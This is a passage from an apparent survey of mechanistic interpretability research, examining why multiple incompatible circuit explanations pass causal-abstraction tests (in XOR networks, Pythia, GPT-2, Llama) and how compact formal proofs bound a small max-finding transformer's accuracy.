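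The researchers kept the behaviour and the method of simplifying it fixed, so any conflicting explanations would compete with each other rather than serve as complementary accounts for different audiences.

### Four searches through one small network

Méloux and colleagues trained the network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. These nine variables are few enough for a computer to try nearly every explanation of a given kind.

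Interpretability researchers usually either find a circuit first and then ask what its parts compute, or start with a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network that could carry it out. Méloux and colleagues tested both approaches, using two searches for each.

They first listed every possible circuit and tested each one by deleting everything outside it and running what remained. Eighty-five circuits still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they went through the neurons layer by layer and listed every logic gate that each neuron could represent, given the gates assigned to the neurons feeding it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 complete interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

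Méloux and colleagues next started from algorithms. XOR can be written as 56 formulas that use only AND, OR and negation and are shallow enough to fit the network. They tested two algorithms by hand, trying every way of assigning the intermediate steps to groups of neurons and scoring each assignment by IIA. After they set aside redundant versions, 159 assignments had a perfect score, including some for each algorithm. The two approaches together produced 45,702 explanations of a nine-variable network, most of which they judged incompatible with one another.

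### How one neuron can pass for two different gates

A second network of the same size shows where these numbers come from. It had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations in total, and Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In half of them, the first neuron is a NAND gate, which gives 0 only when both inputs are on. In the other half, it is a NOR gate, which gives 1 only when both inputs are off. The two readings use different thresholds for counting an activation as 0 or 1.

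| Inputs that are on | Activation of the neuron | Value if the threshold is −0.003 | Value if the threshold is 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One | Between the two thresholds | 1 | 0 |
| Both | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | | NAND | NOR |

Both readings fit the neuron's activations on every input, and under either one, later neurons can take gates that make the whole circuit compute XOR. But the activations fall into three bands, and the search allowed each neuron only two values. A variable with three values (none, one or both) would preserve all the information in both readings. Some of the conflict therefore comes from representing a three-valued variable with only two values.

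The algorithms in this network are also less varied than the count suggests. Four of the 56 formulas had perfect mappings, twelve in total, and all four rely on the same two facts, whether both inputs are on and whether at least one is. The first formula checks that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. The second negates the claim that both or neither are on, which is logically equivalent to the first, and uses the same neurons with 0 and 1 swapped. The other two repeat a step that doesn't change the answer.

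The tests still don't settle where the network records whether at least one input is on, because two different neurons in the first layer each pass. An auditor checking a developer's claim about one of them would find that it passes perfectly and might never learn that the other passes too. The totals therefore overstate the number of different algorithms, but removing the duplicates still leaves more than one explanation.

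### Wider networks, extra tasks and a digit classifier

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for searches that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for those that started with algorithms. The number could plausibly have fallen instead, because training might leave most of a larger network's neurons idle. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The medians leave out networks in which the search found nothing, and the circuit counts are lower bounds because the search skipped the densest circuits.

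Giving a network more tasks had the opposite effect. The researchers trained networks with hidden layers of three neurons to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number of explanations per gate fell significantly as they added gates, up to four, after which there was no clear change. Perhaps a network with more tasks has fewer unused parts in which a second explanation could fit. That would be encouraging for large commercial models, which perform many tasks, but these models are also far wider, and the experiments do not show which effect would be stronger.

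Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its first layers were too big to search, but the final part had only three neurons per layer, and there they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole classifier has at least 3,209, because that circuit could be combined with each of the ones they found. The researchers take this as a sign that the problem does not disappear with scale, but the evidence is weak because the part they searched was about as small as the XOR network. Better evidence comes from pretrained language models, in which other researchers have found several circuits for the same behaviour.

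### Why an unrestricted alignment map proves nothing

Every perfect mapping in the XOR network depends on an alignment map. Most research on causal abstraction uses linear maps, which can rotate or stretch the space of activations but not bend it. The justification is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store each piece of information along directions in that space. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require linear maps, and growing evidence indicates that networks store some information in other ways.

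Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some such restriction, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of strings of text and of digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer preserves full information about the input.
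3. In every layer, there is some setting of the activations that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the correct answer for every input.

The team argues that these are reasonable for modern language models. They prove that, if numbers have unlimited precision, the second almost certainly holds for an untrained transformer, the standard design for such models. The third can fail in theory, because some models cannot produce every word in their vocabulary, but this seems rare in practice.

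The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. There are more real numbers than inputs, even when the list of inputs is infinite, so the map can encode the entire input in each of its coordinates. A single coordinate is then enough to work out the value of any variable in any algorithm. If nobody intervenes, the map translates the codes back into the original activations, and the network gives its usual correct answer.

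An interchange intervention on one coordinate puts the source's code in that coordinate and keeps the base's code in all the others. No input produces this combination by itself, so the map can translate it into any activations that are not already in use. The proof uses activations that make the network produce whatever output the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and there are always enough of them for every such combination.

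Every swap then succeeds, for any algorithm, because the map computes the correct answer and sets the activations to produce it. A perfect IIA under such a map is no evidence of how the network normally reaches its answers. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting. They also note that the theorem shows only that the map exists, not that a researcher could find it with limited data.

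### Algorithms found in untrained language models

Their experiments suggest that researchers can often find one. The team used small reversible neural networks as non-linear maps and trained them to maximise agreement with a chosen algorithm. One task closely resembles the gate model described earlier. The network being explained receives two pairs of short lists of numbers and must decide whether both pairs match or neither does, as opposed to only one.

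With linear maps, the intermediate comparisons were easy to find in the early layers and much harder in the third, a pattern an engineer could use to decide where to look. With non-linear maps the pattern disappeared, and IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also scored over 80 per cent on untrained networks with random weights. But one algorithm, which copies the first list and computes the answer directly from it, stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small for it, so their results in practice still fell short of what the theorem allows.

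They then turned to Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Each model reads a sentence that introduces two people and ends with one giving something to the other, and it must supply the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm has a single inner variable, which records the order of the names. The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million did not. The non-linear maps nevertheless reached 100 per cent IIA on untrained models of every size.

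The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training. An eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA before, during and after that point, so its score did not show when the model learned the task. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only later in training, and linear maps came close only at the end. The complexity of the map needed for a high score may therefore be more informative than the score itself. Sutter and colleagues found this intuitive, but they could not turn it into a formal argument for linear maps.

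A test using names absent from the maps' training data was more discriminating. IIA was low on sentences with these names, although the maps worked on new sentences containing familiar ones. An auditor could ask for this kind of check without settling how networks store information. It would catch a map that had memorised its answers, but passing it would not prove that the network uses the algorithm.

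### Linear maps can also connect unrelated directions

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that allowing only linear maps does not fully solve the problem with unrestricted ones. A linear map can join a direction that distinguishes between inputs to a separate direction that changes the output, even if the network never uses the first to set the second. The paper calls the result a parasite feature.

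To illustrate the trick with invented numbers, suppose a layer stores the gender of a sentence's subject as g, which is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". The layer also stores a number n, and the network outputs "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both, and gender does not affect n.

A linear map can define a new variable u = n + g and keep g as a second variable. Then u is −2 for the man and 0 for the woman. If a researcher copies the woman's u = 0 into the sentence about the man and leaves g at −1, converting back gives n = u − g = 1, and the network outputs "are". The swap appears to show that feminine subjects cause plural verbs. The researchers found a map with this effect in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model.

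That result would not mislead anyone, because the unaltered model does not use plural verbs after "the woman". A more worrying case involves two-digit addition in Meta's Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters. The model could plausibly have a variable for carrying the one, as an interpretability benchmark had proposed, but rotations had failed to find it. The researchers used a slightly more flexible method, a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, and the variable seemed to appear. When the model is adding 27 and 64, successfully swapping in the variable's value from a sum with no carry changes the answer from 91 to 81.

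To test whether the model relied on those two coordinates, the team deleted them. Accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting two random coordinates left it at 99.12 per cent on average. The model could evidently still add almost perfectly without the supposed carry variable. Because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts, the team treats this as strong evidence, but not proof, that the model did not rely on it.

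*Parasite Features* also proves that suitable linear maps exist whenever the inputs form two compact, well-separated groups along one direction and another direction steers the output strongly enough. It proves the same for rotations under stricter conditions. But the definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally independent, and the paper gives only informal conditions for that. Anyone who knows English can judge that the two are unrelated in the gender example, but this would be harder in a network that does something no person understands.

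A researcher can check whether a feature is real by moving activations around the two-dimensional plane that the map has found and recording how the output changes. For a real feature, such as the link between a singular subject and a singular verb, the inputs already lie in the regions that produce their outputs. For the parasite features, all the inputs lay in a region where the output did not change, and the direction separating them was at right angles to the one that altered the output. A developer could include a plot of these output changes alongside an IIA score, which would give an auditor much better grounds for accepting the claim.

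### Simplicity, completeness and guarantees

Another remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation that passes. In the second XOR network, this would discard the two formulas with a redundant step and settle the dispute about the algorithm, because the remaining two are equivalent. But it would not help us choose between the two neurons that may record whether at least one input is on, since both versions are the same size. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it has one more node than a completely different one.

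They see more promise in a stricter use of causal abstraction, in which an explanation must account for every state of the network or give a causal reason for leaving something out. This would address several of the problems above. The neuron with three bands of activation would need a variable with three values, and an account that mentioned only one of the two competing neurons would have to explain what the other does. The proof of the 2025 theorem would also no longer work as it stands, because it uses the spare unit in each layer to store information about the base input.

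A rule that favours completeness would lead to larger explanations. The simplest formula for the second XOR network assigns roles to two neurons and the longer formulas assign roles to four, so the rule would prefer the longer formulas, which a rule favouring simplicity rejects. A strict version would also rule out the gate model of the thirteen-variable network, because four of the network's units correspond to nothing in the model. We could keep everything in an explanation of a network with nine or thirteen variables, but a complete explanation of one with billions of weights would be too large for any human audience. Levins saw the same difficulty in brute-force models of ecosystems.

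In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) look for conditions under which a method is guaranteed to recover the right smaller model from measurements of the network, rather than proposing an algorithm and testing it. The main condition is that low-level variables influence each other through a few hidden factors. For example, if ten variables each affect the same ten others, there are 100 arrows between them, but a single factor in the middle reduces these to 20.

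A second condition, which they call the anchor assumption, makes the factors identifiable. Roughly, each factor must have some low-level variables that influence only that factor, and some that only that factor influences. Nobody has to know in advance which variables these are. If both conditions hold, every solution is a simple reparameterisation of the true model, so solutions can differ in things like labels and scales but not in causal content. The XOR searches lacked this kind of guarantee. Saulus and colleagues tested the theory in simulations where they knew the correct answer, and also examined what their method learned from a network that does arithmetic.

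The guarantee holds only when its conditions are met, and someone would have to establish that for each network. Ordinary network layers may meet them with little benefit. If every unit in one layer affects every unit in the next, a single factor can describe all the connections between them, but that factor has to carry everything the first layer passes on, so the resulting model would be valid but not much simpler. The method is more promising for networks whose influences divide into distinct groups, which are also the networks that different audiences could most easily read in parts.

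### When one explanation among many is good enough

A final reply is that uniqueness does not matter. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it lets people predict and control the network, and having several such explanations does no harm. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and point to an earlier dispute. Makelov and colleagues had argued that some interventions work by activating normally dormant pathways, and so misrepresent the network. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that explanations found this way still allow prediction and control. According to Méloux and colleagues, stating the purpose of the explanation resolves the disagreement.

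The reply works well for some audiences. A regulator who asks whether the second input affects the XOR network's output will get the same answer from every explanation that passes, because they all reproduce XOR. A proof checker needs only one valid argument for a claim, however many others exist.

It works less well for the engineer, because two explanations can agree on every swap tried so far and still imply different repairs. If she wants to stop the network from registering whether at least one input is on, the two explanations imply removing different neurons. At least one of these repairs could fail, and she can't tell which from the perfect scores. The carry variable in Llama has the same weakness, since changing it can shift an answer by ten, but deleting it hardly affects the model's ability to add. Being able to control the network in the cases tested so far therefore doesn't establish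 which parts it depends on.

Whether the auditor can rely on a claim depends on its wording. She can replicate the finding that "swapping this neuron's value changes the output as our algorithm predicts," and a rival explanation does not make it false. The claim "this is where the network stores the information" also implies that the rival is wrong, which a perfect IIA cannot support. Developers who accept the pragmatic view should make only the first kind of claim and say which inputs, swaps and class of maps they tried.

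## Language-model circuits with different parts and the same behaviour

Pretrained language models also have many circuits that pass the same tests, although the models are too large for researchers to count them all, as they did in the XOR network. Two searches of one model often return different circuits that both perform the task. The model may contain several mechanisms that compute the answer differently, or a single mechanism that researchers can describe by listing different parts. A causal model meant for every audience has to include all the mechanisms if there are several, but any of the circuits might do as a description if there is only one.

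The parts are mostly attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process it at each position. Connections carry the output of one part to later parts, and the circuits in this section are mostly lists of connections.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that several mechanisms produce the same behaviour. They studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the task of naming the person who receives something. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. When all connections outside a circuit were set to zero, that circuit still ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. Chen and colleagues conclude that both mechanisms are active when the model runs normally.

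In their own deletion test, removing the first circuit left 93 per cent of the second circuit's connections in place, yet accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Perhaps both circuits rely on the few connections they share, or perhaps the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit when the first is missing. Either way, the second circuit does not take over when the first is removed. Testing a circuit in isolation shows what its parts can do, which may differ from what they do in the intact model.

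### Copying common and less common words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. They kept the task the same and varied only how common the words were. The model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again. The correct continuation is the sixth word, so the model has to copy but doesn't need to understand the words.

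The researchers sorted words into four frequency bands by how often they occurred in the Pythia models' training data. Each band had 703 lowercase words, with the same mix of word lengths. A control condition drew on all four bands and used common words more often, as ordinary text does.

They found the circuits with ACDC, an automated search that tests a model's connections one by one. ACDC replaces the signal on a connection with the signal from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the five repeated words. If the output hardly changes, ACDC drops the connection. The researchers ran it three times for each of the five conditions, with new words each time, on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

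Removing any one of these circuits reduced copying accuracy to below 0.5 per cent, so none of the models had a complete second route for copying that avoided the circuit ACDC had found.

At first, the circuits seemed to specialise by word frequency. Two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands. In the four larger models, circuits for less common words were also bigger, and they worked better on common words than circuits for common words did on less common ones. Someone who compared only the lists of connections could easily conclude that the models had separate mechanisms for less common words.

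To check this, Makou and colleagues started with a strict core of the connections that appeared in all five conditions, then added the connections that appeared in only one. Specialised connections should mainly help the condition they came from, but these helped the others almost as much. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and 73.3 points on the others, so 97 per cent of the benefit transferred. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only one point.

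| Pythia model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Share of circuit accuracy from the strict core | Share of benefit that transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% | 81% |
| 160 million | 0.59 | 0.56 | 67% | 93% |
| 410 million | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53% | 96% |
| 1 billion | 0.48 | 0.47 | 45% | 94% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.39 | 0.37 | 14% | 97% |

Overlap here is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The strict core performs badly in the largest model. A looser core, containing connections found in at least three of the five conditions, recovers at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Adding the connections found in only one condition to this looser core barely improves performance.

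A likely explanation is that a signal can often take any of several routes. ACDC has to keep one of them, and small differences between the inputs determine which. ACDC therefore keeps few connections in all five conditions, and adding almost any route improves a core that lacks one.

Repeated searches within one frequency band support this explanation. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections appeared in all three circuits from the same band. Yet circuits were about as accurate on another run's words as on their own, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.02 across the five models. Much of the apparent specialisation is therefore variation that ACDC produces even within one band.

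The researchers also ran interchange interventions on the whole models rather than on the circuits. They copied all the activations at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the output followed the copied activations at least 94 per cent of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within them. Because these swaps moved the whole internal state, they didn't need an alignment map flexible enough to fit any algorithm. But they worked best in late layers, where the model may already have computed its answer, so they reveal less about how it did so.

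### Checking that the tests can find two mechanisms

A test that never finds different mechanisms would also have produced these results, so Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicates which rule to apply. One rule is to find an earlier appearance of a symbol and copy what followed it. The other is to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

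Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but left the memorised answers intact, and disabling the MLP blocks in those layers did the opposite. So before they searched for any circuits, the researchers knew that these six models had two mechanisms.

The same procedure then distinguished the two mechanisms in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and were almost perfectly interchangeable. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This makes the result for word frequency much more convincing, although rules that rely on different kinds of component are probably easier to separate than mechanisms that arise in ordinary training.

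A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. Between 94 and 99 per cent of the benefit transferred across frequency bands, but this time the circuits for less common words were not consistently larger.

The evidence covers only one family of small models, two narrow tasks and mostly one search method. The copying tests could reliably detect an advantage only if it was at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also treated each component as a whole, so they could have missed specialisation inside one. The researchers do not claim to have settled whether the models contain parallel pathways. Their results directly support the more modest conclusions that ACDC's output is unstable and that several circuits can do the same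 job.

### Keeping a connection or keeping everything a component sends

The way researchers score a circuit can hide these differences. Suppose an attention head sends its output to 200 later components, and the circuit includes only one of those connections. Edge-level evaluation keeps that connection and corrupts the other 199. Source-level evaluation keeps all 200 because the head belongs to the circuit.

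Source-level evaluation therefore gives credit for connections that the search never selected. Makou and colleagues scored the strict core of the largest Pythia model both ways. The core's accuracy was about 12 per cent at edge level and 97 per cent at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points.

The source-level score is a reasonable test of whether a set of components is enough to perform the task, but it can't support the claim that particular connections between them are enough. If a developer reports the score without saying how she obtained it, an engineer could end up trusting a wiring diagram that fails when run as drawn.

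### Rewording the prompt

Changing the wording of a prompt may alter a model's computation more than changing the frequency of its words. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in the smallest version of GPT-2. The prompts used several sentence templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. The researchers conclude that the model really uses different circuits for different templates.

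That is plausible, because a new template can change where the relevant words appear and what comes between them. But the copying study shows that low overlap alone is weak evidence that the mechanisms differ. Measuring how well each template's circuit performs on the other templates would be a more direct test.

Some of the variation comes from the data and the search method. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that the effects of individual connections, measured exactly, varied widely from one input to another, even within one task. Circuit searches average these effects over many inputs and keep only some of the connections, so a small change in the data can produce a very different circuit. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem with a new way of scoring connections. Across fresh samples of data, their circuits were at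 least as consistent as those from the leading method.

Calling two mechanisms the same also requires a definition that doesn't depend on matching parts. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two accounts are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. In practice, they make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit. They then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other model. If not, the two models probably share a mechanism.

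They tested the idea on transformers they had built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some of the models sorted the list and others counted. On a scale from 0 to 1, different sorting procedures had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another, but only 0.01 to the counting procedures. The method could help establish that a small model explains a larger one. But researchers first need a circuit to know which components they can safely alter, and an unreliable circuit could undermine the comparison.

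### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

Researchers often support an explanation by changing a group of neurons and showing that the model's answer changes. For example, when Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 neurons from a model, the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used smaller models and different neurons to ask how much of such a group is necessary.

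The experiments used questions with two steps. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to identify Simba and then name Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected twelve neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. This usually made the model rank the intermediate answer, such as Simba, above the final one, while replacing twelve random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve.

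| Model | Questions whose answer flipped | Neurons in the smallest subset that flipped an answer | Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 | 7 of 8 |

Simple addition can produce two non-overlapping subsets of neurons that each change the answer, even without two separate mechanisms. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 points and each of the twelve neurons can reduce that lead by 0.5. Any five neurons can then flip the answer, so two separate groups of five can each do it. If the lead is 4 points and the neurons work the same way, flipping the answer takes nine of them, so any two groups that flip it must overlap.

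The real neurons behaved roughly like this, in that adding up their individual effects, with some scaling down, predicted the effects of most subsets well. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions on which the model had a small lead, but for only 4 of the 13 with a large lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off between small and large after seeing some of the results, and so presents this pattern as exploratory.

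The groups had similar effects when Yavuz rephrased a question but much weaker effects on other questions. But inserting activations from an unrelated two-step question also substantially reduced the model's preference for the right answer, so part of the effect came from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba".

This is a pilot study by a single author, with at most eleven questions per model. The largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion in Goodfire's example. All the subsets come from twelve neurons that Yavuz selected mainly for their individual effects, so a set that is minimal among those twelve may not be minimal in the whole model.

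### Zeroing a neuron or giving it another input's value

Yavuz also found a group of neurons that looked important under one intervention and irrelevant under another. A small Qwen model had to choose the right capital city from two options. Setting the activations of twelve selected neurons to 0 cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons had similar effects on reworded questions and on new ones, so they passed the usual checks.

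Yavuz then tried resampling, which replaces each neuron's activation with the value it takes on another input. Using values from other questions about capitals barely changed the model's preference, because the neurons had nearly the same activations whichever country the question was about. Zeroing removed a steady signal that the model needed to answer well, but the experiments gave no sign that the signal contained information about any particular capital.

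An engineer who plans to delete the neurons needs the zeroing result, because deletion would remove their steady signal. Someone who wants to know where the model represents Paris learns more from resampling. But a reader given only the zeroing result could easily conclude that these neurons store facts about capitals.

### Editing the parts and explaining the computation

An engineer who wants to stop a Pythia model from copying could disable any of the circuits that ACDC found, since removing a whole circuit almost eliminated the behaviour. But those circuits contain hundreds or thousands of connections, and other abilities may depend on some of them. She would probably prefer a smaller edit, which requires knowing exactly which parts matter in the intact model.

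An engineer who tests connections one at a time may wrongly conclude that none of them matters. Chen and colleagues found three connections in GPT-2 that together, on their own, produced the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. Even after she finds a combination of edits that works, the engineer would have to try it on new wordings, because Wu and colleagues warn that the effects of such edits on unfamiliar templates are hard to predict.

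Circuits with different parts can support the same account of what the model computes. In the copying task, some attention heads record which word came just before each position. Others, called induction heads, use that record to find where the current sequence appeared earlier and copy the word that followed. Makou and colleagues found both kinds concentrated in the strict core of the larger models. In the one-billion-parameter model, the strict core contained every head they labelled an induction head. Researchers could therefore explain copying in the same way whichever of that model's circuits they had extracted.

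That account would be enough for a regulator who asks whether the model can repeat a sequence of unrelated words from its prompt. It would also help the engineer decide where to look, but she would still have to run the edited model to check whether the copying had stopped and whether anything else had broken.

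## A transformer that finds the largest number, explained to an engineer and to a proof checker

Running a model shows what it does only on the inputs tried, whereas a proof can also cover the rest. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) was the first detailed test of whether researchers can turn a mechanism they understand into a short formal proof.

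The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP block. On average, the models gave the right answer on 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs. There are only 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, so the researchers could run every one and compare each proof's result with the model's actual accuracy.

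### The engineer's account: attend to larger numbers and copy them

The attention head scores each number in the input and converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. In these models, a number's score rises by about 1.236 when the number rises by 1. Each share is proportional to the exponential of the score, so a number gets about e^1.236, or 3.44, times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1.

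The head then copies what it attends to. Each number raises its own output score by about 21.7 more, on average, than it raises any other number's. The table shows the effect for the input 12, 40, 38, 39.

| Number in the input | 12 | 38 | 39 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention relative to 40 | almost 0 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Share of attention | almost 0% | 6% | 21% | 73% |

On these average figures, the output score for 40 is about 11 points ahead of the score for 39, so the model answers 40.

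Two other parts of the model could affect the answer, but both effects are small. The attention scores depend slightly on where each number appears, and a direct path carries the last number to the output without passing through the head. When Gross and colleagues set the positional part of the attention scores to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but all four numbers are that small in only one input in 7,000.

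The engineer can therefore summarise the model in a sentence: it attends more to larger numbers and copies them. She can also use the ratio of 3.44 to work out where the model is most likely to fail. If the input contains one 40 and three 39s, the 39s together get 0.87 times as much attention as the 40. The model still answers 40, but 40 leads by only about 1.5 points. If training had produced a ratio below 3, the model would have answered 39.

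### What a proof of accuracy contains

Gross and colleagues set out to prove that a model's accuracy over all inputs is at least some number b. Their proofs have two parts. The first is a program that reads the model's weights and calculates b. The second is a mathematical argument that, for any model of this design, the program never returns a number higher than the true accuracy. A reader needs to check the argument only once and can then run the program on each of the 151 models. The researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in one run of the program.

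Two proofs are easy: running the model on every input gives its exact accuracy but takes a very long time, and stating that accuracy is at least zero takes no time but is useless. A proof between these extremes must cover every input without running the model on each one, and an account of the mechanism can help with that.

Any such account leaves parts of the model unexplained. Zeroing or resampling those parts, as in the circuit tests, does not rule out that they make the answer wrong on some untested input. Gross and colleagues instead use pessimal ablation, which gives the unexplained parts the values that would most harm the model's performance. If the model's answer is still correct with those values, it is correct whatever those parts actually do.

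On the input with one 40 and three 39s, for example, the three 39s would together get more attention than the 40 if its position lowered its score by just 0.14 relative to theirs. The positional terms average about 0.31 in size, so in the worst case they could easily do this. The direct path could also reverse a lead of 1.5 points, since its entries are about 2.5 in size. A proof that doesn't calculate the effects of these parts on this input has to count it as a failure, even if the model gets it right.

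### Shorter proofs with weaker guarantees

Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing the proof. The table gives the averages for three of them.

| Proof | Cases it goes through | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Combinations of two numbers | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

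The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It replaces each input with simpler ones that contain at most three different numbers, which are the largest, the last, and one other. For 12, 40, 38, 39, the simpler inputs include those with a 40, a final 39, and two copies of 12, 38, or 39. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 12 and 38 can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone. If the model gets all the simpler inputs right, it must get the original right too. If it might fail on any of them, the program counts the original as wrong, which is one reason the guarantee is lower than the true accuracy.

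The number of combinations in this proof still grows with the cube of the vocabulary. That is manageable with 64 numbers, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words would have 125 trillion combinations of three words and only 2.5 billion combinations of two. The sub-cubic proofs therefore consider only two numbers at a time. They rely on the engineer's finding that attention depends mainly on the size of a number, whatever the last number is. The program groups all the numbers well below the largest and assumes that the model copies them in the most harmful way any of them allows. When the runner-up is too close to the largest number, the program counts the model's answer as wrong without further analysis.

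The advantage over brute force grows quickly with input length. Gross and colleagues trained 604 more models on other versions of the task, including some with twenty numbers. Running every input of that length would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3 did, so nobody could get a guarantee by testing alone. The cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent for the twenty-number models in under two minutes.

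### Removing individual techniques from the proof

The sub-cubic guarantee of 70.2 per cent depends on techniques for limiting worst-case assumptions, including one for assumptions that contradict each other. As an invented example, suppose a model's lead is the sum of two terms that both depend on the largest number. The first term is 0 when the largest number is 20 and 10 when it is 40. The second is between 9 and 11 when the largest number is 20 and between -1 and 1 when it is 40, depending on other details. The lead is at least 9 in both cases.

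A program that finds the worst value of each term separately gets 0 for the first and −1 for the second, so it guarantees only −1. But these values can't occur together, because the first requires the largest number to be 20 and the second requires it to be 40. Gross and colleagues solve this with the "mean+diff" trick, which moves the average of the second term into the first before looking for the worst case. The first term is then always 10 and the remainder is at least −1, so the guarantee is 9. Without this trick, the sub-cubic guarantee falls from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent.

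Other techniques matter when the proof also simplifies the model's tables of numbers. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a table into simple patterns, ordered by size. In the table of attention scores, the largest pattern is about 620 times the size of the next one and represents the size of the number the head attends to. The proof can keep that pattern and bound the effect of the rest. The researchers tried the standard bound from the SVD and a tighter one of their own.

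| What the proof simplifies | Guarantee with the tighter limit | Guarantee with the SVD limit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | 67.5% | 28.4% |
| Direct path | 63.3% | 0.0003% |
| Both | 61.0% | 0.0003% |

The direct path hardly affects what the model does, so the engineer leaves it out. But when the proof uses a crude bound for it, the guarantee falls to 0.0003 per cent, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, presumably ones in which the same number appears four times. These simplifications also save little or no computation in a model this small. The computation they need grows more slowly with size, so they would be worthwhile only in larger models.

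### How small leftovers compound

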